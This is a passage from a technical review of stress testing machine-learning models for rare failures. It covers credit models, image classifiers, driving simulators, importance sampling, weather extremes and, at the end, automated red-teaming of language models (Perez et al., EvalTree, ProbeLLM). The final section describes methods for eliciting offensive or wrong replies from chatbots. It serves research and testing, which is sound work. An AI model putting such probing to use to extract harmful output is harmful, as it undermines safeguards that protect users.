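$$v_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat{y}_{ik} - \hat{y}_i\right)^2}$$

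If a borrower's original default probability is 10% and two altered versions give 8% and 14%, the volatility *v* is about 3.2 percentage points. The test doesn't require knowing whether the borrower defaulted, because it only compares the model's predictions with each other.

They compared a linear model, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the same Taiwanese credit-card data that PiML uses. With 5% noise in the numeric attributes, XGBoost's predictions changed 23% more than the linear model's, and the neural network's changed 18% more than the linear model's. When they also changed the customers' sex, education and marital status, the neural network became the least stable because it relied more on those attributes. XGBoost still had the highest AUC on the altered records, and they preferred it.

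Prakash and colleagues find volatile regions by fitting a decision tree to each record's volatility, much as WeakSpot fits one to the errors. High volatility isn't always a fault. A customer's default risk should jump when they miss a payment, so a good model will be sensitive there. The researchers therefore compare the volatile regions with a plot of how predictions normally change with each attribute.

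They also try to keep the altered records plausible. They move correlated attributes together, so that last month's bill doesn't rise while this month's falls for no reason. They pull back values that fall outside the range in the data, and they allow only combinations of categories that already occur in the training data.

But those precautions keep the test close to the existing data. For example, if no customer in the training data is both divorced and a university graduate, the test will not create one. The test can show that a model is unstable around existing records, including unusual ones, but it reveals little about conditions far from any of them.

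### Generating images of rare combinations

Image generators can produce combinations that are missing from the data. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which creates descriptions of rare images, generates images from them, and runs a classifier on the results.

In the main PromptAttack experiment, the researchers described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. This gave 18,720 combinations, too many to test, so they chose 1,230 that together covered every combination of values for any three attributes, a standard called three-way coverage in software testing. They generated 16 images for each with Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, and ranked the combinations by the classifier's median probability for a wrong answer. PromptAttack fixes its list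 of combinations in advance, unlike a sequential search, which uses each result to choose the next test.

One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowploughs. Changing only one of the properties did not fool it, so testing snow, orange paint and rear views separately would have missed the problem. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and photographed in snow, and that a rear view hides the plough that would normally distinguish the two vehicles.

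Explicitly describing the rare properties produced many more images that had them. In another experiment, the team generated 40,000 pictures of cars and counted how many fell into each of 100 combinations of colour, background and type. When the description was just "An image of a car", the rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the descriptions named every combination equally often, each combination made up at least 0.5%.

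### Checking that created cases are realistic and correctly labelled

A created case is useful only if its label is right. Developers can usually keep the original label after adding a little noise or a mild blur, because a slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Stronger changes can destroy the information needed to recognise the object, and if a person can't recognise it either, the model's failure doesn't reveal a weakness.

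Generated images are riskier because they don't come from a labelled original. Metzen and colleagues use the requested class as the label, so if they ask for a minivan and the generator draws a snowplough, a classifier that answers "snowplough" is marked wrong. To guard against this, they give the word "minivan" extra weight in the description, which made the generator draw the requested class more reliably. They also use the median over the 16 images, so that a few bad images have little effect. However, a classifier could be confidently wrong on 30% of the images and still have a normal median.

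According to CLIP, an average of about 89% of the car pictures showed the requested combination. In a test with planted weaknesses, an older version of Stable Diffusion worked better than two newer ones because its images followed the descriptions more closely. Image quality mattered less for this purpose, and lowering it did little harm.

Comparing classifiers is another way to check that the images really show minivans. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the orange minivans as snowploughs, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1% of the same images. If most of the images had shown snowploughs, both networks should have labelled them that way.

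Finally, the team found 16 real photographs that matched the description. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowploughs, and ConvNeXt-B mislabelled six the same way. The weakness therefore extends to real images, and generated images can badly understate it. With 6 errors in 16, the 95% interval for ConvNeXt-B's error rate runs from about 15% to 65%, far above 1%. The real photographs may have been harder for other reasons, and testing a matching set of ordinary minivans would help to separate those reasons from the effect of the rare combination.

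When most of the images generated for a description are wrong, no automatic check can rule out a false alarm, so a person has to look at the images. The tests may also miss other weaknesses because the generator can't draw a condition or because the condition, such as a particular arrangement of objects, is hard to describe in words.

Synthetic data can also make estimates for small groups steadier. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) compared estimates of a model's performance on subgroups with reference values. The largest errors were smaller with synthetic test data than with real test data. However, a generator trained on very few examples of a group may reproduce the quirks of those examples, which can make an estimate wrong even if it is steady.

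### Predicting which forecasts will fail

Developers can also train a second model to recognise inputs on which the first is likely to fail. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024), Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues did this for a model that forecasts monthly time series such as sales or tourist numbers. They described each series by features such as its trend and variability, marked the 10% of series with the largest forecast errors, and trained the second model to predict which series would be in that group.

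Because large errors were rare, they created more examples of them. Their simplest method, SMOTE, picks a series with a large error and one of its near neighbours that also has one, then creates a new set of features somewhere between them:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \lambda\,(z' - z), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A related method, ADASYN, creates more of these examples where the two groups are hard to separate. The table shows the second model's AUC for predicting large errors on later data.

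| Dataset | Series | No created examples | SMOTE | ADASYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 1,428 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.728 |
| M4 | 48,000 | 0.566 | 0.709 | 0.713 |
| Tourism | 366 | 0.730 | 0.761 | 0.787 |

Without the created examples, the second model was barely better than guessing on two of the three datasets. That is surprising for M4, where the top 10% should include about 4,800 large errors to learn from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from balancing the two groups during training rather than from new information in the created examples.

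The forecasting model is never run on the created examples, even though the method is described as stress testing. The examples are rows of features labelled "large error", and they aren't turned into new series to forecast. The label is also an assumption, since a series halfway between two difficult ones might be easy. The method helps to predict familiar kinds of failure, and a user could refuse forecasts that it flags, but it can't discover new kinds because every created example lies between failures that have already happened. It also became less accurate when Inácio and colleagues restricted it to rarer, larger errors.

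### Testing corner cases whatever their likelihood

Developers can create cases to test almost any condition, so they have to decide which ones are worth the effort. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that some conditions are worth testing even if they are very unlikely. An average score weights every case and every mistake equally, so a self-driving car's failure to recognise a can on the street counts as much as its failure to recognise a pedestrian. A model with 99% accuracy could still have its most dangerous faults in the remaining 1%.

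One response is to keep likelihood in the calculation and multiply it by the harm. Suppose a car misidentifies a can on one drive in 1,000, with a harm of 1, and a pedestrian on one drive in a million, with a harm of 100,000. The expected harm per drive is 0.001 for the can and 0.1 for the pedestrian, so the rarer failure matters a hundred times as much.

But developers often don't know the likelihood. If a condition never appears in 10,000 random cases, it could still affect up to about 0.03% of all cases, and the data can't distinguish that from one in a billion. A condition can also become common when somebody uses the model in a new place. Developers can judge the severity of a failure without knowing how common the condition is or will become. Metzen and colleagues, for example, found that some image classifiers labelled up to 25% of generated pictures of certain groups of African people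 as apes. A company would want to know about that even if its users rarely upload such pictures.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues compare stress testing with software engineering, where testers write specific cases that a program must pass, including unlikely ones. They recommend ranking the cases by severity, testing the model with the rest of the system, and publishing the results with the model. They also want developers to plan the tests from the start.

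A model that handles one picture of a condition may fail on the next. Even if it passes 20 independent examples out of 20, its true failure rate on that condition could be as high as 14%, so a useful test needs many varied examples. The number of conditions someone could imagine is also unlimited, so passing a long list of tests does not show that the list was complete.

### How banks stress their models

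Banks have done this kind of testing for years because a credit model trained on data from good economic times may fail in a recession. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) describe four groups of tests in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*.

| Test | What the bank does | Limitation for rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Scores the model by loan type, credit score or groups of similar borrowers | Rare groups have few records |
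| Reliability | Calculates a range of likely outcomes around each prediction | A range that is right on average can be wrong for a small group |
| Robustness | Adds small amounts of noise to the inputs | The altered records stay close to real ones |
| Resilience | Scores the model on different periods and simulated downturns | A new crisis may not resemble past ones |

They recommend split conformal prediction for reliability. The bank measures the model's errors on loans it set aside from training. If 90% of the forecasts are within $400 of the true value, the bank reports each new forecast as a range of $400 either side. The range will contain the true value about 90% of the time as long as new loans resemble the ones set aside, which they don't in a recession. Even in normal times, 90% is an average across borrowers, so the range could contain the true value only half the time for 2% of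 them and 90.8% of the time for the rest.

Banks also monitor whether their borrowers are changing. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), compares the share of borrowers in each category at two dates:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where *pᵢ* is the old share and *qᵢ* is the new one. Suppose the share of unemployed borrowers rises from 2% to 6%. The index is only 0.046, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.1 means no important change. A rare group can therefore triple in size without setting off an alarm. A bank that knows its model is weak on such a group should track the group's share directly.

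US bank regulators revised their advice on these tests on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

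The new guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance says banks may test a model on data left out of development or data from other periods, compare it with alternative methods, and check data quality. It says the amount of testing should depend on the model's complexity and importance. The passages on testing and validation don't specifically recommend reporting results by subgroup or testing under extreme conditions, so each bank has to decide whether to look for rare failures.

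The 2026 guidance keeps some ideas from the 2011 text. Sudjianto and Zhang report that the 2011 text warned about two sources of risk, errors in a model and the use of a sound model in conditions it was not designed for. The 2026 guidance warns about both. The 2011 text also said that developers and users could sometimes do validation work most effectively, and the 2026 guidance suggests that developers test models with users. It adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk department. It also lets a bank that urgently needs a model use it before validation is complete, if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use.

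SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and other AI models, such as a neural network that predicts defaults, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). So a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications has to choose suitable tests and controls under its own risk policies. In April 2026, the OCC said the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

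## Searching simulators for rare failures and estimating their rate

If developers have a simulator, they can replace a fixed list of stress tests with a search that uses each result to choose the next test. This suits systems such as self-driving cars, where a failure may occur only if several things happen in a particular order.

A search may find a failure within a few runs, but it doesn't show how often that failure will happen in use. Developers need other methods to measure the failure rate, which is the probability of failure under a stated distribution of conditions.

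### Adaptive stress testing at a pedestrian crossing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb. The team knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would find failures caused by it.

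In one scenario, a pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. Each step of the simulation then works like this:

1. The search program picks six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian and sends the faulty measurements to the car's tracking software, which smooths them.
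3. The driving program decides whether to brake, and the simulator moves the car.
4. The simulator reports whether the car hit the pedestrian and how unusual the six numbers were.
5. The search program receives a reward based on that report and picks the next six numbers.

The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -\ln(1+M) & \text{for each step before that} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a collision} \end{cases}$$

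*d* is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. *M* is the Mahalanobis distance between the six numbers and normal behaviour, which is steady walking with no measurement errors. The penalty for a step two standard deviations from normal is ln 3, or about 1.1, so ten such steps add up to about 11. The penalty for missing the pedestrian by three metres is 13,000. The program therefore learns to cause a collision, and then to do so with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

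In this scenario it needed almost none. A pedestrian who keeps walking reaches the middle of the lane in 2.9 seconds, and the car covers about 32 metres in that time. Because the car ignores the pedestrian for the first part of the walk, it has too little time to stop. The best path the program found had a total penalty of only 1.7. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car look for people beyond the kerb.

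In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and caused the collision, so the team learned nothing about how to improve the car. The search produced these scenarios because the team had counted every collision as a failure. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) revisits the same crossing using a set of formal safe-driving rules called RSS.

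The reward also measures likelihood only roughly. Under the bell curves the team assumed, four disturbances of one standard deviation each are together about 400 times as likely as a single disturbance of four standard deviations. But the four small ones carry a total penalty of 2.8 and the large one a penalty of 1.6, so the reward would steer the program toward the less likely path.

### Two ways to run the search

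Koren and colleagues tried two search programs. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences and spends most of its time on the branches that have done best. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to propose disturbances from the current positions and speeds.

The neural network found lower-cost collisions than the tree search in all three scenarios. The team says it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but their results show this for only two scenarios. In the scenario with the four-metre start, it used 800,000 steps against the tree search's 1.85 million, or 43%.

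The tree-search counts are also the average for one run multiplied by 100, the number of runs taken as enough to trust the result. A single tree search reached its first collision in that scenario after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the neural network used. However, the neural network's count includes the steps it spent improving the path, so neither comparison is quite fair.

A search can find failures faster if it uses failures from the system's training. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) trained a braking program over 15,000 simulated approaches to an obstacle, on a road with a patch of different grip. They then looked for starting conditions that still made the trained program fail. Random testing took an average of 30,298 runs to find each of ten failures. A network trained to predict failure cut the average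 to 24, and sampling from a mixture of bell curves fitted to past failures cut it to six.

In a longer comparison with 100 failures, random testing averaged 22,252 runs per failure. At that rate, a developer who ran 15,000 random tests, the same as the number of training runs, would find no failure about half the time. The guided searches are much faster, but they rely on the remaining failures resembling those from training.

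### Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning

In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared two search methods on image classifiers. They used computer models of objects from 55 classes, such as lamps and pianos, and let the search control nine lighting and camera settings. For each class, they started with the object the classifier recognised most confidently.

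One method was Bayesian optimisation. It uses the results so far to estimate the classifier's loss at every untried setting, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tests the setting with the highest value of

$$a(s) = \mu(s) + \kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

where μ is the estimated loss, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose one setting has an estimated loss of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.2. With κ = 2, their values are 0.7 and 0.8, so the method tries the less explored setting.

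The other method was reinforcement learning. A network chose the nine settings one after another, and training raised the probability of choices that led to high losses.

The table gives the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer.

| Classifier | Search method | Start | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
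| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |

Bayesian optimisation found weaknesses sooner, but reinforcement learning eventually found more severe ones. Bayesian optimisation is therefore a better choice when each test needs a lot of computation, as with a detailed simulator. Its own calculations also get slower as results accumulate, so it suits short searches.

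The final gap may be smaller than it looks. The procedure scores each search on its last image rather than the worst one it found, which is how AlexNet's figure could rise from 64% to 66%. Bayesian optimisation keeps trying uncertain settings, so its last image may not be its worst. Reinforcement learning also used batches of 32 images. If each iteration was a batch, it tested about 16,000 images of each object, compared with about 500 for Bayesian optimisation.

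Shu and colleagues also tested whether a search can find a condition that training left out. They trained ResNet34 only on images taken from within 30 degrees of horizontal, then let the reinforcement-learning search use any camera angle. On images of cans, the classifier's mistakes formed two large clusters, one of views from above and one of views from below. The search found both gaps without any information about them, although camera angle was one of the settings it could change.

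### Following the gradient of a weather model

Some simulators are differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect the outcome. A search can then adjust thousands of values at once in the direction that moves the outcome fastest toward failure.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used this to create an extreme storm with NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. They searched for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have turned it west to the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. In simplified form, they minimised

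$$J = (x - g)^2 + \alpha\,\overline{\Delta^2}$$

where *x* measures the storm's strength at the target location, *g* is the strength they wanted, and the last term is the average squared change to the starting conditions. A further term suppressed noise. They ran the forecast, calculated the gradient, adjusted the starting conditions slightly and repeated this 1,000 times.

The altered Fiona turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The 919 hPa figure depends on α, which the user chooses. Raising α fivefold gave a storm of about 940 hPa, and removing the penalty gave 896 hPa, so the result is one possible storm and doesn't estimate the worst that could happen.

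The simulated storm may also be inaccurate, because the grid NeuralGCM used for the search was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. With unaltered starting conditions, it forecast a pressure of 976 to 990 hPa for Fiona over most of the two days, when the actual pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa. Running the altered starting conditions on a finer grid produced a slightly weaker storm, with a pressure of 929 hPa. The cold air mass that merged with the hurricane was also close to the coldest on record for the time of year.

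Gradient search needs a simulation that is differentiable end to end. Tree search and Bayesian optimisation need only the results of each run, so developers can use them on a driving program whose workings they can't see.

### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of any failure. A search's success rate does not measure that probability. For example, Vardhan and Sztipanovits's mixture model found a failure in about one run in six, while random testing found one in about 30,000 runs.

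The most likely failure can also be a small part of the total failure probability. Suppose a car has one path to a crash with a probability of one in 10 million, and 1,000 other paths with a probability of one in 100 million each. The total probability of a crash is about 101 in 10 million, so fixing the most likely path would prevent only about 1% of crashes.

A search may find one failure and never reach the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that search methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, describe the same problem with reinforcement learning and propose a search that tracks how well it has explored each area. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability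 Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses Bayesian optimisation to estimate the overall probability of failure, and also finds individual failures in the process.

### How many plain simulations it takes

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw conditions at random with their real-world probabilities, run the simulator and count the failures. If the true rate is *p*, the relative standard error after *n* independent runs is

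$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on the expected number of failures, *np*, where *n* is the number of runs and *p* is the true failure rate. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means about 100 million runs.

Tests that find no failures still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer who sees no failures in a million runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in a million. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

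The same rule applies to the altered Fiona. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting conditions, about as large as the changes in their search, and none came close to the altered storm. This suggests that such changes would produce a similar storm less than 0.3% of the time in NeuralGCM. The runs are too few to show whether the probability is one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

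### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then gives each failure a lower weight to compensate. If *P*(*x*) is the real probability of a set of conditions *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

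Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in one drive in 10,000, and the car hits 1% of these pedestrians. The failure rate is one in a million. A developer could make the pedestrian run out in half of all simulations. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 would include a running pedestrian and about 100 would end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{20{,}000} = 0.000001$$

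The relative error is about 10%, the same as from 100 million plain runs.

The estimate can be too low if the simulation leaves out other kinds of failure. Suppose a cyclist swerves in another 1 in 10,000 drives and the car hits 2% of these cyclists. That adds two failures per million drives, so the true failure rate is three in a million. If the simulation never includes swerving cyclists, the estimate will still be one in a million, with the same small margin of error.

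Including swerving cyclists very rarely hardly helps. If a cyclist swerves in one simulation in 10 million, each cyclist crash has a weight of 1,000. A study of 20,000 runs has about one chance in 25,000 of including such a crash. If it does, the estimated failure rate jumps to 5%. The average over enough studies would be right, but almost every study would report a failure rate of one in a million.

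Weights also vary widely in long simulations, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. A 100-step run has a weight of about 0.00007 if every action is 10% more likely in the simulation than in reality, and about 38,000 if every action is 10% less likely. A few runs with large weights can then largely determine the estimate.

### The speed-up claimed for vehicle testing

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) reduced this problem by changing very few actions. The surrounding traffic mostly behaves as it does in recordings of real driving, but at selected moments one vehicle may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

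Most driving is uneventful, and such a network learns almost nothing from it. The team therefore trained it only on moments when a crash could soon follow. In a separate test, where the goal was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Training on the remaining steps succeeded, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full set failed to learn the task.

The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Plain sampling needs enough tests to produce about 30 crashes, according to its formula.

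| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

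The evidence is strongest for the 400 m highway, because the team also ran about 234 million simulations with ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 in 10 million in ordinary traffic and 3.21 in 1,000 in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as high. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within their margins of error, including for different types and severities of crash. The speed-up was 2,100-fold rather than 20,000-fold because the weights were uneven, so the trained traffic needed about 290 crashes to match the precision of 30 crashes in ordinary traffic.

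The figures for the real car are less certain. It drove on a track among virtual vehicles, so a crash did no damage. Nobody could run 25 million ordinary tests on a track, so that number must come from a calculation or a simulation. If the team calculated it from their estimated crash rate, an underestimate would make the speed-up look larger.

Feng and colleagues also report that their method can fail. When they trained the network on traffic it controlled, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. A likely reason is that the network concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others, as the simulation without cyclists did. They solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy. A developer who looked only at the number of crashes would have preferred the faulty version.

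### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting also makes failures more common, but it doesn't change how the simulated conditions behave. It breaks the path to a failure into stages and estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K$$

At the pedestrian crossing, the stages could be the car coming within 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 metres of the pedestrian, and finally hitting them. The developer runs many simulations and discards those in which the car doesn't come within 16 metres. The developer then copies each remaining simulation from the moment the car reaches that distance, and continues the copies with new random events.

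If a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With *n* runs per stage, and treating the stages as independent, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,n}}$$

This error is 10% when *n* is 5,400, so the developer needs about 32,400 partial runs instead of 100 million complete ones. The real error is usually larger, because copies of the same run share a history and tend to have similar outcomes.

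Splitting depends on a score that shows which runs are heading for a failure. Distance to the pedestrian works for someone who walks steadily into the road, but it works badly for a car that comes out of a side street at high speed, because that car is still far away a few seconds before the crash. The developer might end all the runs that lead to that crash, and the final estimate would not show that they were missing.

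### Heat waves beyond a false ceiling

*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* tested splitting on week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest. Standard splitting copies the simulations that are hottest now. But today's temperature is a poor predictor of a heat wave weeks later, and the method found no events hotter than those expected about once in 100 years. Someone who saw only these results would have concluded that heat waves couldn't get any hotter.

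The alternative method scores simulations with an AI weather model. The researchers trained it on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fast physics-based climate model. They then ran 400 PlaSim simulations of July. At regular intervals, the AI model forecast how hot each simulation would be in early August, and the researchers copied the promising simulations and ended others.

The researchers checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. With 400 simulations, the new method gave accurate estimates for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For an event expected once in 10,000 years, the new method produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. It also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate a probability precisely by a factor of more than 100 for the Midwest,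 but for France the factor peaked at about 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

The AI model estimated probabilities poorly when used alone. Even for events expected once a decade, its estimates from 50,000 directly generated summers were wrong. It could still rank the simulations well enough to guide the search, because PlaSim simulated the weather and the probabilities came from the splitting calculation. An imperfect ranking mostly makes splitting less efficient, unless it is so poor that the search discards whole types of event.

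### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator, and running more simulations doesn't bring that rate closer to the rate on real roads. The heat-wave study contains no claim about how well PlaSim's extremes match the real climate.

The results depend heavily on how simulated people behave. In Koren and colleagues' simulator, pedestrians don't react to the car and on average keep walking, whereas a real person might stop or jump back. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a more realistic pedestrian, trained by reinforcement learning with limits on what it can see and how quickly it can move. It reproduces ten patterns that researchers have observed in how people cross roads. Under the same conditions, it had fewer collisions than the standard pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

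A developer who used CARLA's standard pedestrian might therefore overestimate the collision rate and spend time on crashes that real pedestrians would avoid. Conversely, if simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way in time, a car that brakes too late will look safe.

The estimated failure rate also depends on the probabilities the developer assumes. In the importance sampling example, the estimate is proportional to how often the developer assumes pedestrians run into the road. If they do so twice as often as assumed, the true failure rate is two in a million, even though the calculation gives one in a million with an error of 10%. Developers can at least repeat the calculation with a range of assumptions.

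### Robotaxis and conditions nobody simulated

TTNews (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses.

On 8 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) told developers of driverless cars that it had found a clear pattern of the cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It asked developers to fix the problem and planned to meet them by the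 end of the month.

Such scenes can be rare in the training data and still come up often in use, as can collapsed lungs without a chest drain. If a car encounters one every 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will encounter about 100 a week.

A search that looked only for collisions would miss many of these failures, because a robotaxi can stop in front of an ambulance without touching anything. Developers would have to define blocking an emergency vehicle as a failure before any search could find it, much as Koren and colleagues needed a better definition of which collisions to count.

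The simulator also has to be able to produce the rare conditions. The search at the pedestrian crossing could change how people moved and what the sensors measured, but it could not create a fire or a row of traffic cones. Feng and colleagues list six kinds of condition that an ideal driving test would include. Their own test mainly covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road. It left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, although they say developers could add these with enough data.

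Omitted conditions can make up most of the true failure rate. If a share *u* of drives involves conditions outside the simulation, the overall rate is

$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{simulated}} + u\,p_{\text{outside}}$$

Suppose a car fails on one in a million simulated drives, but one real drive in 10,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, and the car fails on 5% of those. The overall failure rate is then about six in a million, and five of every six failures involve something the simulator leaves out. Running the simulator for longer would give a more precise estimate of only the remaining sixth.

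A developer can learn how large *u* is only from real driving. If the car might fail every time it meets an omitted condition, then to keep these failures below one in a million drives, the developer has to show that *u* is below that rate. By the rule for zero failures, that would take about three million real drives in which the car never meets an omitted condition. If it does meet one, the developer can add that condition to the simulator and run the search again.

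## Probing language models for weaknesses and forecasting rare behaviour

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list all the conditions it might meet, whereas a search in a driving simulator works through a fixed list of settings, such as a pedestrian's acceleration. Outsiders usually can't check the model's training data for gaps either. Failures are also harder to recognise than in a simulator, which registers a collision automatically. Someone has to judge whether a written answer is right, and researchers often use another language model to do this.

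Language models usually generate their answers partly at random, so a model can answer the same question safely 999 times and dangerously once. Developers therefore want both to find the questions a model usually gets wrong and to estimate how often it will give a harmful answer that never came up in testing.

### From hand-written tests to trees of skills

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that borrows its approach from software testing. A tester lists the skills a model needs, such as understanding negation, and writes tests for each. Some tests are simple cases with known answers. Others change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a person's name, or one that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "I hated it" to a film review should not make a model rate the review as more positive. Testers can use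 templates with blanks to turn each idea into many sentences. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Hand-written tests only cover weaknesses that somebody has thought of. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands, but a list of failures doesn't show what the failures have in common.

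*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises the questions in an existing test set into a tree of skills. A language model describes the skill that each question needs, and EvalTree groups similar descriptions into broader and broader skills. It then identifies the branches where the tested model does badly. If a model is right on 80% of mathematics questions and 78% of geometry questions but only 45% of those about rotating solids, the tree can show that the weakness is in rotating solids rather than in geometry as a whole. It can only find weaknesses that the existing questions test.

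### How ProbeLLM searches for new failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that writes new questions as it goes. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, like one of the programs at the simulated pedestrian crossing, but each node in the tree is a question with a checkable answer.

1. The program asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected some failures. These become the starting points of two trees, one for new topics and one for close variations.
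2. It picks a tree, then a question in that tree to follow up.
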